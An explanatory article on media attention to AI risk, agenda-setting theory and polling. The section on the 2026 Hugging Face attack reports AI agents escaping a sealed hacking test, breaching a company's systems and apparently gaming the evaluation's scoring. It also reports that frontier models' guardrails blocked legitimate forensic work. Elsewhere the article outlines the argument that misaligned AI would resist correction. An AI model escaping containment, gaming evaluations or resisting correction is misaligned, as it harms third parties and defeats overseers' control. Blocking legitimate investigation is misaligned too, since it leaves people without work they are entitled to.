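# Public and media attention to AI risk, and its effect on policy

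## The basic ideas: AI risk, public salience and the policy agenda

AI risk means any serious harm that artificial intelligence may cause, from job loss and fraud to human extinction. For decades, a small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors worried about the gravest of these harms. The audience grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and people now discuss AI risk in newspapers, sermons, election campaigns and legislatures. By 2022, political scientists and media scholars had spent more than half a century studying how a problem that worries a few specialists does or does not lead to government action. They developed their ideas without AI in mind, and those ideas fit some aspects of AI risk better than others.

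### What people fear from AI

AI has already caused some harm. Scammers clone a relative's voice and call to ask for money. Amazon scrapped an experimental hiring tool that marked down women's applications. Illustrators lose commissions to image generators. Some people also fear that AI could be used to do damage on a larger scale, such as by breaking into a power grid or designing a pathogen. Others fear that nobody would be in control of AI. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

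The argument for existential risk from AI is roughly as follows. Engineers may one day build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, including the design of further systems. Such a system's goals may not match what its developers intended, because they train for behaviour they can measure and have to infer the rest. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more money and computers, so a system with a slightly wrong goal would tend to resist correction. It would succeed if it were more capable than the people trying to correct it. Critics dispute every step. Some doubt that anyone is close to building such systems, and others expect developers to notice and fix bad behaviour long before it becomes dangerous.

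Before 2022 few people took the extinction argument seriously, and many of them knew one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and made the case on blogs and forums. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known academic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That same year the cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised open letters and funded safety research, partly with Elon Musk's money. A minority of AI researchers shared the worry, most prominently Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, but many of their colleagues found it fanciful. Scholars of discrimination and surveillance objected instead that talk of extinction drew attention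 away from people whom AI systems were already harming.

Present and future harms also differ in the evidence advocates can offer policymakers. A woman who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam can testify before a committee, but people who warn about extinction have to rely on forecasts.

Officials in those years mostly paid attention to other issues. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 strategy documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Officials often wrote about ethics, by which they meant things like privacy, transparency and fairness. But the events and statistics they cited to justify action were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical, and their broad ethical statements often led to no specific proposal.

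### Three agendas

In this literature, an agenda is the set of issues that receive attention at a given time, ranked by how much they receive. The media agenda ranks issues by news coverage, and the public agenda ranks them by what people name as important. The policy agenda is the set of problems that lawmakers and officials are working on. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues and not others get the attention of the media, the public or lawmakers. The three agendas often differ. A story can fill the front pages for a week without changing voters' priorities, and legislatures pass many technical laws that few voters have heard of.

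The classic study of the link between news and public priorities is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, which covers the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked each to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks they sorted the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts into 15 categories. The correlation between the media's emphasis on the main issues and the voters' emphasis was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. This fitted a remark they quoted from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, that newspapers may seldom change anybody's opinion but are "stunningly successful" at choosing the subjects on which their readers form one. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*,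 McCombs lists the cues that show audiences how important a subject is, such as the lead story on page one, a large headline and the opening item of the television news.

McCombs and Shaw also tested a rival explanation, that voters mainly notice news about their own side. If so, the priorities of voters leaning towards the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, for example, should match coverage of his party more closely than they match the news as a whole. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole.

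The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the study's tables name only five main issues. McCombs and Shaw wrote that it did not prove their hypothesis. They had a good argument against influence in the opposite direction, from voters to the media. Five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four originated in Chapel Hill, so the editors were very unlikely to be following opinion there. A common cause is harder to rule out, since editors and voters may both have been reacting to the Vietnam War itself. The best reply is the article's opening premise that most of what people know about politics comes to them second or third hand. This is persuasive for a distant war but less so for AI, because many people use a chatbot at work and can form a view of it without a journalist's help.

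### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when asked, while salience is how high AI ranks among the issues they think about or vote on. Someone may worry a great deal about AI and still leave it off a list of three priorities. McCombs and Shaw asked voters what they were "most concerned about", and then which two or three main things the government should concentrate on. Despite the word "concerned", this kind of question measures priority.

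If 70 of 100 voters say they are worried about AI, but only 5 of those 70 would change their vote over it, then concern is 70 per cent and salience, measured by votes, is 5 per cent. A newspaper can truthfully report that a large majority worries about AI, while a candidate's strategist is more interested in the 5. Those five could decide a close race. If the leader is ahead 52 to 48 and all five switch from the leader to the challenger, the challenger wins 53 to 47. But if three of them want stricter rules and the other two fear that strict rules would hand the technology to a rival country, a candidate who wins over the three would lose the other two. In a district that splits 70 to 30, five votes would not change the result, so neither candidate needs to court them. A politician can ignore the worries of the other 65 without losing their votes until a disaster or a campaign moves AI up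 their list of priorities.

### Framing and the widening of conflict

Once people notice an issue, they can still disagree about what the issue is. Framing is presenting an issue so that one aspect defines it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, says that a communicator does this by selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out. (Entman calls this salience too, but he means how prominent a piece of information is to an audience, not an issue's rank among voters' priorities.) A complete frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. For example, if a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, someone who presents it as a defective product would blame careless engineering and recommend a lawsuit, while someone who presents it as proof that developers cannot control what they build would recommend that they stop building. Moral framing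 presents the question as one of right and wrong rather than costs and benefits.

Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent of people, but by only 22 per cent when Kahneman and Tversky described it as 400 certain deaths. Entman saw a difficulty here for democratic theory. If support for a policy is 40, 50 or 60 per cent depending on the frame, no neutral procedure identifies the public's real opinion, and a lawmaker who wants to follow it does not know which number to use. He acknowledged that frames do not sway readers whose beliefs are firm enough.

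Which frame prevails matters a good deal to the losing side in an argument, because a new frame can bring in new people. Schattschneider's *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) argues that if Harry joins a conflict between Tom and Dick, he changes its nature no matter what he does. A side that expects to win among the existing participants therefore tries to keep the conflict private, while the losers in a private conflict appeal to public authority for relief. His 1960 book, *The Semisovereign People*, compares politics to a street fight. According to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, an unsigned set of student notes, he concluded that the crowd is never really neutral and is as likely as not to decide who wins.

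Much of the early dispute over AI's dangers took place among people who built the technology or studied it. By Schattschneider's reasoning, critics who could not persuade the companies to slow down had a strong incentive to involve parents, unions, churches and voters, while the companies had an incentive to treat the matter as a technical one for experts. But newcomers bring their own concerns. A union, for example, is more likely to get involved over its members' wages than over human extinction. Schattschneider warned that the original participants may find the result extremely distasteful. The level of government also affects how many people can take part. In his example, a dispute that moves from a village of 1,000 to a state of 3.5 million people has 3,500 times as many potential participants. The American argument over whether the states or Congress should regulate AI is partly about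 who gets to participate.

Schattschneider thought the greatest hazard to any cause was a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws public attention away. By this reasoning, a war or a recession could do more to stall AI legislation than any lobbyist. He offered his ideas as a point of view on politics, which he said could not be proved, so it is best to treat them as a source of hypotheses.

### Windows, disasters and boredom

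Attention by itself enacts nothing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) the political scientist John Kingdon set out what else has to be in place, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework as one for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon pictured three streams of activity that run partly independently of one another:

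- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that demands action.
- In the policy stream, loose networks of specialists, mostly out of public view, draft proposals and revise them until they are workable, affordable and acceptable.
- The politics stream contains the national mood, the pressure of interest groups and the question of who holds office.

A policy window is a brief, occasional opportunity for a determined advocate to connect a problem to a proposal that is already prepared and a government willing to act.

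Because the window is short, people have to draft proposals before it opens. A legislature suddenly alarmed about AI will turn to whatever was drafted in the years when the issue got little attention. Schiff used the same framework to suggest why some ethical concerns got further than others in the US documents. Privacy seemed to have technical fixes, so officials could write proposals about it, whereas a serious effort to reduce inequality would have conflicted with prevailing American values. He called these explanations preliminary.

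A policy window often opens after a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful and visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field of policy. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise to expand the issue or contain it, much as Schattschneider would have expected. Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's original notion of a focusing event was too broad. This matters in practice because an analyst with a loose definition can look back from almost any new law and find an event to credit.

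The release of ChatGPT does not qualify under the strict definition, because it was sudden and visible but not a disaster. A slow loss of jobs does not qualify either. An existential catastrophe, the outcome the pre-2022 community feared most, would leave no legislature to respond, so people who want action on existential risk must either point to a smaller disaster or do without one.

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, explained why public attention fades by describing a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, experts are alarmed but the public is not. In the second, a series of dramatic events, or something else, alarms the public, which is also very confident that society can solve the problem soon. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem stems partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. In the fourth, interest declines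 as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then, another issue is usually gaining attention. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But Downs observed that the agencies and programmes governments set up at the peak almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created during the 1960s War on Poverty, which was still operating after poverty had faded as a public issue. A short period of attention can therefore have lasting effects if someone builds an institution during it.

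Downs thought that problems go through the issue-attention cycle when they hurt only a minority, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from their causes, and when they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI easily meets the second condition and, so far, probably the first, which suggests that public attention will fade early. In other ways AI fits the theory less well. Downs held that waves of public alarm owe more to the cycle than to changes in real conditions, and that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards. But AI systems change within months, and the people who fear them most believe that the worst is still to come. A problem that keeps generating new events might hold attention for longer than smog did, or send the public through the cycle several times.

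### Does attention change policy?

Together, these ideas suggest a sequence in which a warning or an accident leads to coverage, coverage raises an issue among the public's priorities, and lawmakers respond. Even if each of these links is real, the sequence may not explain why a particular law passed. Imagine that an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, journalists report it, voters grow alarmed, and a month later the legislature passes a law on computer security. The legislators might have learned of the break-in from a confidential briefing and passed the law even without the coverage. Lawmakers can also influence coverage, as when a senator creates news by holding a hearing. Schattschneider had similar doubts about opinion polls. According to Wikisum, he compared a decade's polls with its history and wondered how much difference the opinions had made.

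Public attention may change AI policy, or attention and policy may both follow from events and from what the technology can do. Timing alone cannot show which is true. Better evidence would come from two legislatures that faced the same events with different levels of public attention and acted differently, or from a surge of coverage that preceded a law when no new harm or capability had appeared. Where the public and specialists want different things, the content of laws is also evidence. If lawmakers act just as fast on AI problems that the press has ignored, attention has little effect. Kingdon's framework also allows for a mixed answer, in which events and public alarm determine when a legislature acts, and the specialists who drafted the proposals determine most of what it enacts.

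## How warnings and incidents become news

AI risk gets into the news either when someone journalists consider worth quoting issues a warning or when an AI system does visible harm. A warning can make the news without any new facts, because the speaker's change of mind or job can be the story. Journalists can report the facts of an accident only after somebody discloses them, and often the only people who know what happened work for the companies involved.

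### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Bostrom's readers already knew the worry, but the letter gave reporters famous names, a demand with a number in it, and the oddity of technologists asking for a halt to their own technology. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, write that much of the media attention afterwards went to long-term risks and human extinction.

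The letter also started an argument, which gave newspapers a second story. Yudkowsky declined to sign and wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too short and that governments should shut AI development down. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, replied with her co-authors that the letter's supporters should instead worry about concrete, present harms.

On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, and newspapers often called him the godfather of AI. He told the paper that part of him regretted his life's work. His warning was more surprising than a campaigner's would have been, because he was casting doubt on the achievement that had made him famous.

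Cade Metz, who wrote that story, is one of a small number of people who produce the AI news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a count by Nguyen and Hekman in which Metz alone had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years. It also cites a finding by Brennen and colleagues that ten AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space in both countries. A researcher outside that group who shared Hinton's fears would have had much more trouble getting into the newspaper.

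The third warning that spring came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Newspapers could print the whole statement in the space of a headline. It proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it. For journalists, the main story was that the company heads were describing their own product as a possible cause of human extinction while continuing to build it.

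### A book, and the insiders of 2026

A second open letter from the same scientists would have been less surprising, and so a smaller story, than the first. By 2025, anyone who wanted the extinction argument back in the news needed a different occasion. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, created one by publishing a book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Neither man had Hinton's scientific standing, and Yudkowsky had been making the argument for two decades. But a book from a large commercial publisher comes with a publication date, review copies and authors available for interview, which gives editors a routine reason to cover an old idea. The title also helped because it states the book's conclusion in six words.

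The warnings of 2026 came from people who worked at the AI companies or had just left them. Employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which made news because they were questioning the pace of work they were paid to do. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than ten per cent, an estimate that was easy to quote because it gave a probability and a deadline. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* credits that figure with making warnings about superintelligence explode "into the public consciousness". NDTV reported that month that Coxon had left before his equity vested, which made it harder to accuse him of talking up his own shares.

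On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI could soon start improving faster than people can follow. He warned that within a year, a swarm of agents similarly misaligned to those behind a cyberattack in July, but more capable, could hypothetically take over the entire internet. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the idea of slowing down, which was itself news because competitors seldom agree in public that their industry should go slower.

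An executive's position gets his warnings covered, but it also gives him a business motive for making them. Gavin Merrifield, who heads the British organisation Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about companies becoming cautious just as their investments looked shaky, when outsiders had been urging caution for years. This objection applies more to Amodei, who still runs his company, than to Coxon or Hinton, who gave something up to speak. It doesn't settle whether Amodei is right, but it gives reporters a reason to ask whether a company that proposes a slowdown would benefit from one.

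### The Hugging Face attack

Amodei's example was a real event. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long series of steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment, and they had got out.

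The public learned about the intrusion at Hugging Face in stages. On 16 July, the company reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a post on its own site, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it did not know whose agent it was.

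With no known culprit, the breach was a story for the technology press. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, covered it in TechRadar's security section on 20 July, with a summary line about a new twist on an old kind of attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, their safety guardrails blocked the work, so it switched to GLM, a Chinese model. The guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This detail soon started an argument. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor and co-chair of the US President's science and technology council, concluded from it that safety restrictions were putting American models at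 a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

Later on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, the company had confirmed this to Hugging Face only that week, and the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

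General news outlets then picked up the story and told it differently. Cameron (2026) wrote in *Scientific American*'s *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "ran amok". A day later, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* described a debate over whether AI needed stronger guardrails. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*, citing Reuters, reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had called for mandatory independent safety testing.

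The only new fact about the Hugging Face attack to emerge between 20 and 22 July was the attacker's identity, but it changed the story in nearly every respect that Entman lists as part of a frame. The problem had been that defenders lacked tools, and it became that a developer could not contain its own models. Blame moved from an unknown hacker and some over-cautious software to OpenAI. The proposed remedy went from fewer restrictions to more. The two sides could both be right, because Sacks was complaining about filters that stop a commercial model from answering, while Casar wanted outside checks on what companies build. But a reader who saw only the word "guardrails" on Monday and again on Thursday would have drawn opposite lessons. This comparison covers only a few reports, so it shows that the framing could reverse within days, but not how much of the press reversed it.

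After covering who was responsible, reporters turned to how much OpenAI had disclosed. On 24 July, Forlini (2026) described growing calls for a fuller account in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Five days later, the same *Fortune* reporter compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven bullet points in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). That day OpenAI added that it was working with outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do.

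The reviewers' work made the story bigger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In July *Scientific American* had described one agent going rogue. AFP's August headline included "Nearly 700 AI agents", and by September writers were calling the agents a swarm.

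METR's findings also suggest that "went rogue", which implies rebellion, is a poor description. METR judged that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. They were trying to do well on the test in ways their developers had never intended, which is less dramatic than rebellion but closer to what researchers who fear misaligned AI have been predicting.

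The attack was a focusing event by Birkland's definition, though an unusual one. It was sudden and did some harm, but much less than an earthquake or an oil spill. Officials noticed at once, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that two members of Congress named the attack when they introduced a bill on 23 July. But unlike with an earthquake, nobody outside the companies could have seen it happen. The public would not have known about it if Hugging Face had kept quiet, and would have heard only about an ordinary data breach by unknown attackers if OpenAI had. The number of AI incidents that reach the news depends on how many companies disclose them as well as on how many occur, so a year with more reported incidents is not necessarily more dangerous.

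### Panic or promotion?

People who study the press disagree about whether its coverage of AI is too frightening or too friendly. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, argues that it is too frightening in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She cites *Time*'s June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", and a headline from the same period about robots rising up like the Terminator. She attributes such coverage to commercial incentives. A *Guardian* writer said in 2023 that his article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best-case ones. A *Financial Times* essay on "God-like AI" was, according to its author, the most-read story on the paper's site the day it came out.

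Weiss-Blatt also thinks reporters leave out who is behind the warnings. She traces the warnings to two overlapping movements, the rationalists around Yudkowsky and the effective altruists, who try to direct charitable money to where it does the most good. She names Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders. She wants journalists to ask who is giving each warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

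Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The article summarises a 2018 study of the British press, which found that nearly 60 per cent of articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A Canadian team found very few critical voices in Canada's established media, and a review of 30 studies found mostly positive evaluations of AI. Nielsen acknowledges that this research generally predates the boom in generative AI.

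Weiss-Blatt and Nielsen both draw on Roe and Perkins's analysis of 671 British headlines from January to May 2023. Weiss-Blatt reports that only 13 per cent of the headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI, while Nielsen reports that they swung between great promise and imminent danger.

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning. Among sentences that mention AI, the share containing a warning tripled. The share of articles with any language of danger rose much less, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

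They also had two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. Before ChatGPT, AI itself was the source of the danger in 31 or 35 per cent of them, depending on the reader, and afterwards in 64 or 67.5 per cent. (In the other sentences AI was, for instance, a defence against some danger.) Much of the increase came from specific abuses like fraud, but vague or very general threats from AI also roughly doubled. So Weiss-Blatt is right that the tone darkened, but ChatGPT was not the only cause. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, so the second half contains the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the first day of news about the extinction statement. Accurate reporting of scientists' warnings would by itself make the word "warn" more common.

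The best figures on how much of the coverage concerned extinction come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to identify and classify the harms mentioned. GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 articles, of which 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risks. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent, legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9 per cent, and environmental risks in 1.86 per cent.

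That is about 1,180 articles on existential risk, or fewer than 3 in every 100 articles about AI. The model made many mistakes. The researchers kept only categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the harms that human readers had assigned to them, and in some of these only 60 to 70 per cent of its labels were correct. If the same rates apply to existential risk, the missed harms and wrong labels partly cancel out, and the true share is a little under 7 per cent. Even if the error were large, existential risk would still be a minor subject.

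The same figures give Nielsen some support. About 62 per cent of all the articles reported no negative effect of AI, and roughly half of those that reported any effect reported only good ones. An article that reports no harm may still be critical, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the press is panicking.

Still, Weiss-Blatt could reply that a count gives *Time*'s cover the same weight as a paragraph on a local news site, although McCombs found that readers judge what matters by placement and headline size. If an article on existential risk draws five times as many readers as an article on some other AI harm, as in the *Guardian* example, then 7 per cent of the articles would get about 28 per cent of the reading. Averaging over nearly three years also flattens peaks like the one in spring 2023. Allaham and colleagues could not collect articles behind paywalls, and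 Ryazanov and colleagues left subscription sites out, so both samples miss much of the coverage in papers like *The New York Times*, which broke the Hinton story.

None of these researchers counted how often journalists mention a source's funders or intellectual circle, so that part of Weiss-Blatt's complaint remains untested, though it has some substance. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as writing in 2024 that the forum's ideas had clearly influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, a statement signed by several company heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because the signatories did not all reach their view independently. But people can also adopt an idea because the argument for it is good, and her questions about money apply at least as well to the industry sources in Nielsen's studies.

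### Whose risks, and whose voices

Outlets also differ in which risks they report. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used the same news database and period as the 27-country study, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings. Among articles that reported harms, 44.6 per cent of those from South African outlets raised socioeconomic or environmental risks, compared with 25.1 per cent of those from Israeli outlets. The study also sorted 7,893 articles from US outlets by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by a fact-checking website. The table gives the share of each group's articles that mentioned a risk.

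| Risk | Left-leaning US outlets | Right-leaning US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but the two groups focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and pictures by Google's Gemini that showed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. Equal coverage of AI bias can therefore lead readers of different newspapers to want opposite laws. In stories about AI systems failing or escaping control, right-leaning outlets concentrated on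 catastrophe and extinction, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on unreliable products with weak safeguards. The right-leaning group supplied only about 460 articles, so its percentages are rough.

Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. The core argument was about hypothetical or existential dangers in 11 of them and about a concrete, present problem in 31. The other 32 had no core argument about risk. After ChatGPT appeared, pieces about present problems increased more than pieces about hypothetical or existential dangers. This counts against the idea, which Nielsen attributes to Weiss-Blatt, that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms, although nobody knows what the newspapers would have printed without such talk.

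University researchers wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, and politicians wrote 14. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and nine of the 14 pieces by politicians made no argument about risk at all. Computer scientists also avoided long-term risk. The 11 pieces about it came mostly from mathematicians, philosophers and economists, and one mathematician wrote four of them. In a sample this small, one prolific writer can be mistaken for a national trend. The sample also consists of argument rather than reporting, and it includes two pieces by one of the study's researchers, which her colleagues coded.

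The latest of these samples ends in October 2024, before the book, the Hugging Face attack and the insiders' warnings of 2026. Comparable counts for 2025 and 2026 do not seem to exist yet, but existential risk may well now take up far more than 7 per cent of the coverage of AI harms, since company executives discuss it openly and reporters have a real escape to write about.

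## How much the public cares, and how polls measure it

In most polls since 2023, about half of Americans or more say they worry about AI, but very few say it decides their vote. Pollsters ask whether people are worried far more often than they ask how important AI is compared with other issues. They also usually ask about AI in general, so a parent who worries about chatbots and an engineer who worries about extinction give the same answer.

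### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington, has one of the longest series of polls that repeat the same question about AI. It asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Date of Pew's survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
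| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

The whole increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. Those eight months included the scientists' warnings of spring 2023, but they were also the first months in which most people could try ChatGPT. Either or both may have frightened people. Over the next two years, the alarm did not fade, as it would in Downs's issue-attention cycle, and it did not grow as the models improved.

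Other series moved differently. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. In YouGov's polling, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in March 2025. These results are compatible because Gallup asks about AI's current effects, while YouGov asks about its future ones. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may become less worried about AI today but more worried about what it will do later.

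Voters clearly expect more change from AI than they used to. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a survey of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 53 per cent expected AI to change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43 per cent in 2023. A difference of more than about four points between two polls of about 1,000 people is unlikely to be due to chance. According to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63 per cent of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm run the Fox surveys jointly, which gives some protection against slanted questions.

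By 2026, pollsters who asked people for their overall opinion of AI mostly got a negative one. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, and Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that 57 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 per cent thought the opposite. In October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked American adults whether AI was good or bad for society. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent answered "bad" and 42 per cent "good". The matching 57 per cent figures are a coincidence, since the pollsters asked different questions of different groups.

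Most of this polling is American, and Americans are unusually worried, so it can be a poor guide to opinion in other countries. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in the spring of 2025, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34 per cent. The share was about 50 per cent in the United States and Italy but only 16 per cent in South Korea.

### Which harms worry people

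Pollsters usually give people a list of harms to rate, so a harm can come first only if the pollster included it. In the October poll, 73 per cent of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. Greater economic inequality came next at 54 per cent. Human extinction was at 33 per cent, which is still a lot for a harm that the press seldom mentioned in the years that Allaham and colleagues studied.

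Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April poll that asked 1,001 voters whether AI helps or hurts various things. Privacy drew the most concern, with 63 per cent saying AI hurts it and 13 per cent saying AI helps. For job creation, 56 per cent said it hurts and 21 per cent said it helps, and for the national economy the split was 42 to 27. More voters saw help than harm only for America's ability to compete with other countries, by 38 per cent to 32.

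Loss of control also worries many people when pollsters ask about it. In Fox's early March survey, 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47 per cent were not very or not at all concerned. The scale had no middle option such as "somewhat concerned", so mildly worried people had to choose between "very" and "not very" concerned.

Job losses rank at or near the top of every list of concerns about AI, but people expect them to fall mainly on others. In Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, a November 2025 survey of 1,005 voters, 58 per cent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, but only 12 per cent of employed voters were extremely concerned about their own jobs. Broader questions in that survey showed the same gap, with 50 per cent considering AI good for day-to-day life but only 37 per cent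 good for society. In the October poll, half of adults called AI good for them personally, although most called it bad for society.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports an odd result from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests campaign messages for Democrats. Blue Rose surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026. It found that 56 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 per cent were concerned about this happening for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes jobs lost to AI. Perhaps the mention of AI made the prospect more vivid, or people were expressing a dislike of AI rather than estimating their own chances. Either way, some of the concern that polls find about AI and jobs comes from the wording of the question.

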